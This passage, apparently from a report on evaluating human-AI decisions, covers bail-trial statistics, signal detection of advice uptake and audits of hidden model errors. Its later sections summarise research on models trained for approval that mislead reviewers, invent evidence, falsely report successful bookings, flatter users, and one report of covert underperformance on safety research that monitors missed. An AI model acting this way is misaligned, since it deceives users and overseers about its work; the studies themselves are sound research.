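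A model update can therefore move cases between strata in two ways. Suppose a new version of the model in the worked example corrects its advice in 60 of the refused cases where the doctor was right. Those become agreeing cases, although the doctor makes the same decisions as before. The model's accuracy rises from 74.5% to 80.5%, but the effect of showing its advice stays at 6.0 points.

The doctors may then notice that the model makes fewer mistakes and begin to trust it more. They still reject its advice in 190 cases. The advice is right in 100 of these and wrong in 90. If they start accepting it in a representative fifth of those 190 cases, they gain 20 correct decisions and lose 18.

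People's responses can also change without an update. Wang and Baiocchi define a case's type separately for a person seeing the algorithm's advice for the first time and for a person who has had it all along. Suppose doctors change 5% of decisions at first and 15% after several months, and the effect in the changed cases is 40 points both times. The average benefit over all cases then grows from 2.0 points to 6.0, and the 4.0-point difference is the effect of getting used to the tool. The benefit can also grow if doctors change the same number of decisions but become better at choosing which ones.

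*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) proposes that judges may become more responsive when a larger share of their cases comes with a recommendation. In Dane County, the judge saw the score in about half the cases, so the strata might differ if the judge saw it in all of them. Imai and colleagues tested whether showing the score on one hearing day affected decisions on the next and found no evidence that it did (p = 0.71). But their simulations suggest that the test would reliably detect only large effects, roughly a 2.7-fold change in the odds of a harsher decision.

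### When to use principal strata

A hospital deciding whether to switch on a tool can use the intention-to-treat effect, which requires fewer assumptions than principal stratification. The extra assumptions are justified when the question concerns a group that can only be defined by potential responses, such as tasks that programmers would finish with or without the tool, or people whom bail would stop from offending. Even then, the evaluator should first calculate the range of possible effects without principal ignorability or similar assumptions. If that range is as wide as the one for preventable cases in the bail trial, a single estimate depends mostly on the assumptions.

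Evaluators who record people's answers before and after the advice can observe response types that drug researchers have to infer. They should record these answers again after each major update to the AI advisor.

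## Comparing the AI alone, the person alone and the two together

Comparing the person, the AI and the pair is easy in the worked example, because the example gives the correct answer in every case. It is harder in the bail trial, because nobody learns what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond (the selective labels problem).

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem at a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. The company had repayment records only for loans the officers had approved. It could therefore check whether the model would have refused the bad loans among these, but not whether it would have found good borrowers whom the officers had turned away. Looking at similar applicants who got loans wouldn't answer the second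 question, because officers may have refused people for reasons they didn't record.

### Comparing two error rates that nobody can measure

A judge makes a false negative error by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, and a false positive error by requiring cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. An evaluator can count the false negatives but not the false positives, so the judge's error rate is unknown both with and without the advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that an evaluator can still estimate the difference between the two rates from a randomised trial.

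Suppose a hypothetical bail trial has 1,000 cases in each arm:

| Decision and result | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 140 | 125 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 560 | 565 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 300 | 310 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. False negatives fall from 140 to 125, which is 15 fewer errors.
2. Because a coin toss decides which cases get advice, both arms contain on average the same number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. Call this number S.
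3. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is a false positive. There are therefore S − 560 false positives without advice and S − 565 with it.
4. Subtracting one from the other removes S and leaves 5 fewer false positives.

The advice therefore prevents 20 errors per 1,000 cases, which lowers the error rate by 2.0 percentage points. If S is 700, the judge makes 280 errors without advice and 260 with it. If S is 800, the numbers are 380 and 360. The data are consistent with any error rate from 14.5% to 44.0% without advice, but the rate with advice is always 2.0 points lower.

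Analysts can use the same data to weight the two kinds of error differently. Suppose the advice had instead made the judge stricter, with 15 fewer false negatives but 10 more false positives. The advice would then help if the errors were equally bad, and do harm if an unnecessary cash bail were more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed crime. D'Amour shows that the weighted difference depends only on how many people an organisation approves and how many of those turn out badly, and many organisations already track both figures.

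The method assumes that the advice is assigned at random and affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. It needs no record of the judge's reasons. But it counts cash bail as correct even for someone who would commit a crime with or without it, in which case bail prevents nothing.

### Why the AI alone can only be bounded

The algorithm never decided a case alone in the bail trial, but the evaluator knows what it recommended in every case. Where the judge and the algorithm agree, they make the same errors, so the comparison depends on the cases where they disagree, and only some of those have a known result.

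In the hypothetical control arm, the judge gave a signature bond to 150 people for whom the AI recommended cash bail. Of these, 40 committed a crime and 110 did not, so following the AI would have removed 40 errors and added 110, a net increase of 70. The judge also set cash bail for 100 people for whom the AI recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if given one. Following the AI would have removed 100 errors if none of them would have committed a crime, and added 100 if all of them would have. The AI alone therefore makes between 30 fewer and 170 more errors than the judge, a difference of −3.0 to +17.0 points.

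The range is 20 points wide because 10% of cases have an unknown result and each could count for or against the AI. With only 20 such cases instead of 100, the AI would make between 50 and 90 more errors than the judge, and the evaluator could conclude that the judge is better. The range narrows as the judge agrees with the AI more often, but only disagreements where the judge is stricter than the AI widen it, because the results are known when the judge is more lenient.

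The other arm can narrow the range further. Suppose the AI recommends a signature bond for 650 people in each arm. Without advice, the judge follows this recommendation for 550 of them, of whom 100 commit a crime. With advice, the judge follows it for 570, of whom 475 commit no crime. Since the two groups of 650 are alike on average, at least 100 people in each group would commit a crime and at least 475 would not. The number who would is therefore between 100 and 175, whereas the control arm alone allowed up to 200. This reduces the range to between −3.0 and +12.0 points.

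### Results from the bail trial

According to Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts from the real trial, the AI recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail in 9.4% of hearings where the judge did not see the advice and 7.4% of those where the judge did. If both kinds of error count equally, the hearings without advice give, on their own, a range 18.9 points wide, and those with advice give a range 14.8 points wide. Combining the two groups and accounting for each defendant's age and record can narrow the range.

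Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the 1,891 cases, with a new crime as the outcome. Giving the judge the algorithm's recommendation made no statistically significant difference to the judge's overall error rate, false negatives or false positives. This was also true among men, women, white people and non-white people separately. The recommendation moved the judge's decisions 5.6 points closer to the algorithm's, but the researchers found no sign that the changed decisions were better.

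The algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. It recommended cash bail in 36% of all hearings, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. The differences in false negatives were mostly not significant. The judge was better than the algorithm if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. Below that ratio the comparison was inconclusive, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

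The paper's abstract goes further than this by concluding that replacing the judge with algorithms gives worse performance. When an unnecessary cash bail and a missed crime are weighted equally, as in an ordinary error rate, the comparison for new crimes was inconclusive. The evidence against the algorithm is stronger for violent crimes. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 draft, the judge did better on violent crimes even if an unnecessary cash bail was only 0.35 times as bad as a missed crime.

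Because the method needs only a recommendation for each case, researchers can test a system that the court never used. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the language model Llama3 the same information the algorithm had used and asked it to decide as a Dane County judge. Llama3 would have imposed many more unnecessary cash bails than the judge did, overall and in every group.

This is weak evidence about language models in general. Llama3 is far behind the models of late 2026, and it had no access to anything said at the hearing. The prompt in the draft also asked for the decision before the explanation, so the model could not reason before it answered. Anyone can repeat the comparison with a newer model on the same cases, but the range will be wide if that model recommends signature bonds for many people the judge gave cash bail.

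The researchers also looked for a rule about when to show the recommendation. The best simple rule showed it only when the algorithm flagged a risk of violence and the other two scores were fairly high, which lowered the estimated error rate by just 1 point compared with never showing it. All these results come from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings.

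### What the AI adds to the person, and the person to the AI

In the worked example, the person and the AI together reach 79.5%. The person alone reaches 73.5%, so adding the AI gains 6.0 points. The AI alone reaches 74.5%, so adding the person gains 5.0 points. Each gain compares the pair with a different alternative, so the two are not shares of a single gain and their sum of 11.0 points has no useful meaning.

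McLaughlin and Spiess use the second split. They call the 74.5% the "triage effect" and the 5.0 points the "response effect". When the software makes no recommendation, their triage effect uses the decision the person would have made without any software.

A small response effect can mean that people judge advice poorly, or that the software has left them little bad advice to reject. Suppose the AI in the worked example could identify the 250 refused cases and gave no advice in them, and people decided those cases as they would have anyway. The joint result would still be 79.5%, but the triage effect would now be 79.5% and the response effect zero, because the software would be doing the filtering that people did before.

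In the hypothetical bail trial, selective labels also make the response effect uncertain. The AI alone makes between 10 fewer and 140 more errors than the judge with advice, so the response effect is between −1.0 and +14.0 points, where a positive value means the judge's response reduces errors.

### The most accurate advisor was not the most helpful

McLaughlin and Spiess designed their hiring experiment so that all the correct answers were known. Each of 1,083 participants made hiring decisions about 25 imaginary applicants. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted (engineering, sales or communications) but not the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. The algorithm had the personality type but not the role. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

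The "predictive" algorithm made the most accurate recommendation possible from personality type, which was to hire everyone except type A. The "complementary" algorithm also recommended rejecting type E. Three of the five type E applicants were good, so this recommendation was worse on its own. But two of those three were engineers, and participants knew that every engineer was good. They needed advice only about the other three type E applicants, and only one of those was good.

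Two other algorithms, "triage" and "complementary triage", made no recommendation for types B and C. The values below for direct use follow from the applicant data McLaughlin and Spiess report.

| Algorithm | Recommendations carried out directly | People with recommendations | Effect of people's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.5% | |
| Predictive | 76.0% | 76.2% | +0.2 points |
| Complementary | 72.0% | 81.6% | +9.6 points |
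| Triage | 74.6% | 78.8% | +4.2 points |
| Complementary triage | 70.6% | 80.1% | +9.5 points |

The complementary algorithm was 4 points less accurate than the predictive one on its own, but people who used it were 5.4 points more accurate. They also departed from its advice more often, in 25.6% of decisions compared with 19.7%. A company would therefore have picked the wrong algorithm if it had chosen the one with the higher standalone accuracy or the one whose advice people followed more often.

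The experiment made it unusually easy for people to filter the advice well. Participants could look up how role and personality related to ability, and the software displayed a reminder that the algorithm had no information about role. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the differences between algorithms were mostly not significant among those 376. The designers also knew exactly what information people had. A hospital that wanted to build a complementary model would first have to find out which cases its doctors already get right.

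### Filtering as signal detection

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe how well someone tells a signal from noise, as when a radar operator decides whether a blip is an aircraft. *Beyond AI advice* applies it to people who disagree with an AI and have to decide whether the AI is right.

In the worked example, the person's own answer is wrong and the AI's is right in 205 cases. The person adopts the advice in 105 of them, a hit rate of 51%. In another 195 cases the person is right and the AI is wrong. The person adopts the bad advice in 45 of those, a false-alarm rate of 23%.

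Both earlier splits follow from these counts. Compared with deciding alone, the person gains 105 correct decisions and loses 45, so the AI adds 60 decisions, or 6.0 points. Compared with always following the AI, the person gains 150 correct decisions by rejecting bad advice and loses 100 by rejecting good advice, so the person adds 50 decisions, or 5.0 points.

An evaluator can calculate both rates from a randomised trial that stores its advice, provided there are no reversed cases and the correct answers are known. The complier-average calculation already divided the 150 moved cases into 105 hits, where the AI is right, and 45 false alarms, where it is wrong. The totals of 205 and 195 come from the control arm, where people's answers differ from the hidden advice in 400 decisions. Of those answers, 205 are wrong and 195 are right.

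The theory separates two reasons for poor filtering. Discrimination, written d′, measures how well a person distinguishes good advice from bad. Response bias, written c, measures how reluctant the person is to accept advice of either kind:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the worked example, d′ is 0.77 and c is 0.35. A positive c means the person leans towards rejecting advice.

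The two problems need different remedies. If training removed the reluctance (c = 0) without changing d′, people would accept more advice, both good and bad, and the AI's contribution would rise only from 6.0 points to about 6.5. If better explanations doubled d′ without changing the reluctance, the contribution would rise to about 11.0. A hospital would therefore gain little here from increasing acceptance alone, because its doctors mainly struggle to tell good advice from bad.

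*Beyond AI advice* applied this model to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People who initially disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. They were more reluctant to take advice than the people in the worked example, and worse at telling good advice from bad.

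That filter worked poorly with those AIs. People rejected most of the bad advice they disagreed with, but they also rejected most of the good advice, which was more common. The AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. Applying the two acceptance rates to these shares gives a rough estimate that the two together were about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the person alone (21 × 0.34 − 13 × 0.20) and about 3.5 points less accurate than the AI alone (21 × 0.66 − 13 × 0.80).

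The paper proposes asking a second person who hasn't seen the advice to decide whenever the first person and the AI disagree. In a simulation that combined the answers of unaided people, this made accuracy 4.5 points higher than with ordinary advice (interval 3.7 to 5.3). Someone would have to pay for the second opinion, which was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

### Evidence from many experiments

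*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest early review, is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

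The average combines losses in some cases with gains in others. According to the summary of findings in *Confirmation bias* (2025), pairs typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, and better than either alone when the person was stronger. Pairs also lost performance on decisions but gained on creating content.

Signal detection helps explain why a stronger AI can make the person's filtering harmful. Suppose a new model in the worked example is right in 85.5% of cases, while people alone are still right in 73.5%. In 280 cases only one of them is right, the model in 200 and the person in 80. If people keep the same hit and false-alarm rates, the pair is right in 81.9% of cases. The pair is now 8.4 points more accurate than the person alone, up from 6.0, but it is 3.6 points less accurate than the AI alone, whereas with the old model it was 5.0 points more accurate.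 People may come to trust the new model more, which would reduce this loss.

In October 2026, the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review, and the pattern is the same:

| | 2024 review | 2026 update (95% interval) |
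|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The second row of the update is based on only 171 results, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone. If a study reports only the gain over unaided people, readers cannot tell whether the people improved on the AI's performance or made it worse. Comparing the pair with the better of the person alone and the AI alone is also slightly unfair to the pair, because picking the higher of two measured averages tends to select one that chance has raised.

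Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular hospital or office. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but studies were not randomly assigned to use that arrangement. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process and describe this as a sanity check.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) asks whether the losses in the 2024 review partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. People judge advice better when they learn the correct answer after each case, because they find out when the AI is reliable. Experiments that give little feedback may therefore underestimate what experienced users can do. But many workplaces also give little feedback. A judge never finds out which cash bails were unnecessary, so selective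 labels make it harder for the judge to learn and for the evaluator to measure.

### When the person can talk to the AI

The accounts above assume that the AI gives one piece of advice, which the person accepts or rejects. In a conversation, the person can also ask questions, correct a misunderstanding or supply a missing fact. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) compared the two situations using data from earlier experiments.

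In the first dataset, 667 people answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Alone, they were right 55.5% of the time. GPT-4o alone scored 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B alone scored 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, the researchers estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and working with Llama raised it by 16. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions that the model couldn't solve by itself.

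In the second dataset, 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. We would expect this from the four types of case, because if advice only moves people towards itself, wrong advice can only reduce the number of correct answers. In the worked example, the AI is wrong in 255 cases. People are right in 195 of these without the advice and 150 with it.

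Improvement on questions the AI gets wrong on its own is therefore a useful sign that people are doing more than filtering. It isn't conclusive, because the AI may answer correctly when someone phrases the question differently. The person would still have contributed, but by rephrasing the question rather than by judging the answer.

Conversation also makes it harder to separate the AI's contribution from the person's. The advice someone receives depends on what they typed, so the model's benchmark answer is not the advice they accepted or refused. An evaluator can still compare the accuracy of the AI alone, the person alone and the two together, but can't interpret the difference between the pair and the AI alone as the effect of the person choosing which advice to accept.

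The results also depend on the users. Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with an AI correlates only partly with skill at solving problems alone (about 0.64 in the group they could measure best). In the experiments with fixed advice, people differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. Someone who defers readily will look like a good user of an accurate model and a bad user of an inaccurate one. Selecting trial participants for their unaided skill may therefore give a poor estimate of how other users would perform with the same AI.

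## What selective uptake hides about a model's failures

In the worked example, the AI is wrong in 25.5% of all cases, but only 14% of the advice people accept is wrong. People refuse bad advice more often than good advice, so an evaluator who looks only at accepted advice will underestimate how often the model fails. The table divides the 1,000 recommendations by how the person responded and whether the AI was right.

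| Person's response | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts, and would have decided the same way anyway | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Accepts only because of the advice | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| Refuses | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| All | 745 | 255 | 1,000 |

People reject 150 of the AI's 255 wrong recommendations (59%) and accept the other 105. In 60 of those 105 cases, the person would have made the same mistake without the AI, and in 45 the person gave up a correct answer because of the advice. People also reject 100 correct recommendations, which brings the number of wrong final decisions to 205.

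A hospital that keeps the same tool, doctors and workload can rely on the joint result, because that is what its patients get. But it needs to know about all 255 errors if it wants to give doctors less time per case or let the AI decide alone. The developer also needs to know about them to improve the model.

### Caught errors leave no trace in the results

When a doctor rejects a model's wrong diagnosis and makes the right one, the model's error doesn't show in the outcome. A review that starts from bad outcomes can therefore find the 105 errors that doctors accepted, but none of the 150 they caught.

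A model can even get worse without lowering joint accuracy. Suppose an update makes the AI wrong in 60 cases where it and the person used to agree on the right answer, and people reject the new advice in all 60. The AI's accuracy falls from 74.5% to 68.5%, but joint accuracy stays at 79.5%. The only sign of the decline is a drop in acceptance from 75% to 69%.

The hidden errors lower joint accuracy when people become less careful. Suppose tired reviewers refuse half as often and are no better at choosing what to refuse. They now accept 125 recommendations they would have refused when rested, 50 of them right and 75 wrong. Joint accuracy drops from 79.5% to 77.0%, although the model hasn't changed.

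Some outcome measures also miss errors that people accept. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), participants wrote cover letters with an AI assistant whose suggestions included deliberate errors. One group accepted more of these suggestions than the other and left more grammatical errors in its letters. But the evaluation of the letters' relevance, clarity and tone found no significant difference between the groups.

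### The errors that get through are the convincing ones

People are more likely to accept some kinds of model error than others. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested how AI errors affect people who report illegal online content and must name the legal provision it violates. Advice that was nearly correct reduced their accuracy more than advice that was far from correct.

Omissions are also hard to catch, because the page contains nothing to object to. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 51% of the false positives the researchers had planted, but only 40% of the false negatives. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deleted passages. Human reviewers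 might miss different errors.

Training can make a model's errors more convincing. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kind of outputs that human judges prefer. If the judges can't see an error, the training doesn't discourage it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approved the output of two small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. After training, they approved 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, depending on the training method, and 14.3 points more of the programs, but the share that was correct barely changed. Among questions that one model got wrong both before and after training,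 people's approval of the wrong answer rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The equivalent rise for programs was 18.3 points. The trained models sometimes invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people ran.

The programming result partly follows from the design, because the training reward depended only on whether programs passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. People with more time would probably have caught more errors.

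Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model often told the user that the booking had succeeded. In simulated therapy conversations, models learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward them for it, even when just 2% of users would. An average over all users would barely show a failure this rare, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often didn't detect the problem either.

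In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute applied the same reasoning to AI systems that do research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that training for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They did not measure this effect, but their argument fits the results of Wen and colleagues.

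The problem may also start before approval training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, at each stage of training in three small open models. Training on people's preferences increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of it was already present after an earlier stage, in which the models learned to imitate example answers. Agreeing with the user is different from making a wrong answer convincing, so this doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues. But it suggests a developer can't remove sycophancy just by changing approval training.

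Poor work can also escape notice for other reasons. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks presented as work on AI capabilities. It also reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this covert underperformance.

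### When the advice repeats the user's own view

If a doctor types "I think this is pneumonia, what do you think?", the AI may repeat that diagnosis. The doctor will probably accept the advice, but the agreement is weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 published cases. Each model listed possible diagnoses from the case description alone, then again after reading a clinician's reasoning. Each time, it was instructed to do its own analysis. The share of lists that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

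The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when given an expert's reasoning, partly because the expert's list already contained it. When given misleading reasoning, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, but the drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the clinician input was written for the experiment, and newer models may behave differently, so a hospital should repeat the test with its own model and notes.

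In the worked example, suppose the AI sees the person's first answer and repeats it in 160 of the 400 cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. The person would have switched to the AI's answer in 60 of these cases and refused it in the other 100, with the same mix of right and wrong answers as in the remaining cases. The AI's accuracy falls only from 74.5% to 74.1%, and acceptance rises from 75% to 85%. But the person loses the benefit of the advice in the 60 cases where they would have switched, so joint accuracy falls from 79.5% to 77.1%. A model that always repeated the person's answer would be accepted 100% of the time and would not change the person's accuracy.

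The AI could still affect people's confidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why even a perfectly rational person can be misled. If the AI picks examples because they fit the person's theory, and the person mistakes them for a fair sample, each example strengthens the person's belief without adding any information.

Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians who use easily swayed models get the AI's opinion before entering their own. An evaluator can also record the model's advice before and after it sees the user's view. Comparing the two shows how much of the agreement is due to the user's influence on the model.

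### Acceptance can rise while the tool becomes less useful

Companies often track acceptance because software can count it automatically, but a rise in acceptance can look like an improvement even when the advice has become less helpful. Suppose an update leaves the AI's accuracy at 74.5% but makes 50 of its errors convincing enough that people accept them instead of rejecting them. Acceptance rises from 75% to 80%, but joint accuracy falls by 5.0 points, and the effect of offering the advice drops from 6.0 points to 1.0.

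| Change to the worked example | Advice accepted | AI alone correct | Person with AI correct | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 74.5% | 79.5% | +6.0 points |
| 50 refused errors become convincing | 80% | 74.5% | 74.5% | +1.0 point |
| People accept 50 more correct recommendations | 80% | 74.5% | 84.5% | +11.0 points |
| AI repeats the person's answer in 160 cases | 85% | 74.1% | 77.1% | +3.6 points |
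| Tired reviewers refuse half as often | 87.5% | 74.5% | 77.0% | +3.5 points |

When people accept 80% of an AI's advice, its effect could be 1.0 point or 11.0 points, even if the AI's own accuracy is the same in both cases.

Acceptance can also fall when people start using a tool better. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a short proposal. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. Students who only chose which suggestions to adopt accepted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones. Students randomly assigned to write a reason for each decision accepted 86% of the sound ones and 41% of the flawed ones.

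Total acceptance fell from about 73% to 64%, and the share of accepted suggestions that were flawed fell from 45% to 32%. The students became better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, with d′ rising from about 0.5 to 1.3. The comparison covered 129 students in one course, and many of their written reasons were superficial.

User ratings have a similar weakness. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of the same model, which differed only in their instructions. In a benchmark where a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and a version told to agree with users 8.7%. Yet people found the accurate version less satisfying than any of the others. The versions did not differ detectably in how good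 people's final emails were or how often people changed their opinions, so the low ratings were not a sign of worse results.

### A tutoring trial that counted errors in edited drafts

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When students got a question wrong on Eedi, an online maths platform, 91 of them received a written hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. Each chat was randomly assigned to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The supervising tutor could approve, edit or replace each message before the student saw it.

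After a LearnLM session, students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The 95% credible interval for this 5.5-percentage-point difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the result is also compatible with no benefit or a small loss. The same tutors worked in both kinds of session, and some said they had learned from LearnLM's questions. If they applied what they learned in the sessions they taught alone, the trial underestimates the difference.

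Tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unedited. LearnLM did not write to students unsupervised in any arm, so nobody knows how students would have done if they had received the other 926 drafts unchanged. The tutors' edits suggest that supervision mattered. Pacing was the main reason for 44.3% of the edits, often because LearnLM kept questioning students who had already found the answer and wanted to move on.

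The trial reports five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts, and no harmful content. The paper describes this as an audit of the full set of messages, but according to its methods section, the reviewers coded only the drafts that tutors had changed. Five errors in 926 changed drafts is 0.5%. The 0.1% figure is correct only if none of the 2,691 unchanged drafts contained an error. If tutors had overlooked errors in 1% of those, there would be about 27 more, and the total error rate would be 0.9%.

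Tutors had read every draft and presumably fixed the mistakes they noticed, so the drafts they left unedited may well have had a lower error rate than the ones they edited. But any errors in the unedited drafts were ones a tutor had missed, and these are the errors that reached students.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. The approval rate in the paper's abstract is higher, at 76.4%, because it counts drafts as approved even if tutors changed one or two characters. Most of these changes removed an emoji, but one corrected the highest common factor of 6 and 9 from 2 to 3.

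### Verification bias and its correction

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a screening test and only patients who test positive get a biopsy. Nobody looks for the cancers the test missed, so the test appears to detect almost all cancers. Researchers call this verification bias. With AI advice, the person's decision corresponds to the test, and a refusal corresponds to a positive result.

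Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*, showed how to correct for it. Suppose an evaluator in the worked example checks all 250 refused recommendations but only 100 of the 750 accepted ones, chosen at random. The evaluator finds 150 errors in the first group and 14 in the second. The correction scales the 14% error rate up to all 750 accepted recommendations, which gives 105 errors, and adds the 150:

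| | Checked cases only | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 164 of 350 (46.9%) | 255 of 1,000 (25.5%) |
| AI's errors that people caught | 150 of 164 (91.5%) | 150 of 255 (58.8%) |
| Correct advice that people accepted | 86 of 186 (46.2%) | 645 of 745 (86.6%) |

Without the correction, the AI looks less accurate than it is, and its reviewers appear to catch almost all of its errors but reject most of its good advice.

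The method assumes that, among recommendations with the same response and recorded characteristics, whether one was checked is unrelated to whether it was right. Random selection guarantees this, but checking the accepted cases that led to complaints doesn't, because those are more likely to contain errors. The method also needs some checked cases in each group. It can't correct the LearnLM error rate because the published review contains no unedited drafts to scale up from.

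### Auditing both accepted and refused advice

The most direct remedy is to have independent experts check random samples of accepted and refused recommendations. With 100 of each, the estimate for the worked example would be 25.5%, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points. Checking 136 accepted and 64 refused recommendations would take the same work and reduce the margin to 5.3 points. The larger sample should come from accepted recommendations because there are three times as many of them, even though errors in them are less common.

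Auditors shouldn't know whether the original user accepted the advice, since a colleague's approval may influence them. The panel in the Kenyan trial, for example, reviewed red alerts whether or not officers had followed them. Auditors should also reach their own answer before they see the AI's, because an error that convinced one doctor may convince another. If auditors missed half the errors in accepted advice, they would estimate the AI's error rate at 20.3% instead of 25.5%. More time helps, as does information the original user didn't have, such as a later test result.

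A log of overrides costs less than an audit and can show which failures recur, as the tutors' edits did with pacing. But the log alone doesn't show which overrides were right, so the evaluator has to check a sample of them before treating them as model errors. The log should include the exact advice, the model version, the final decision and the user's reason.

Asking people directly whether they agree with advice can reveal judgements that their decisions don't. When asked, the experts in *EduPanel* objected to 44% of the AI's planted errors and only 10% of its correct outputs. Their decisions made them look unable to tell the difference, because they revised 17% of their own ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong.

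*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical model from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant invented information in 6.5% of its responses. Such reports can include errors that never influenced a decision, but they leave out errors the doctors didn't notice.

### Planting errors on purpose

An evaluator can insert known errors into an AI's advice to measure how many of them people miss. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that did this in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians,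 the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Those who received the flawed version scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

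The 14.0-point loss is an average over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. A model that made such errors in 5% of real cases would then lower the average score by about 1.4 points. The trial measures the harm from errors, not the tool's overall value, because the comparison group received error-free advice and nobody worked without advice.

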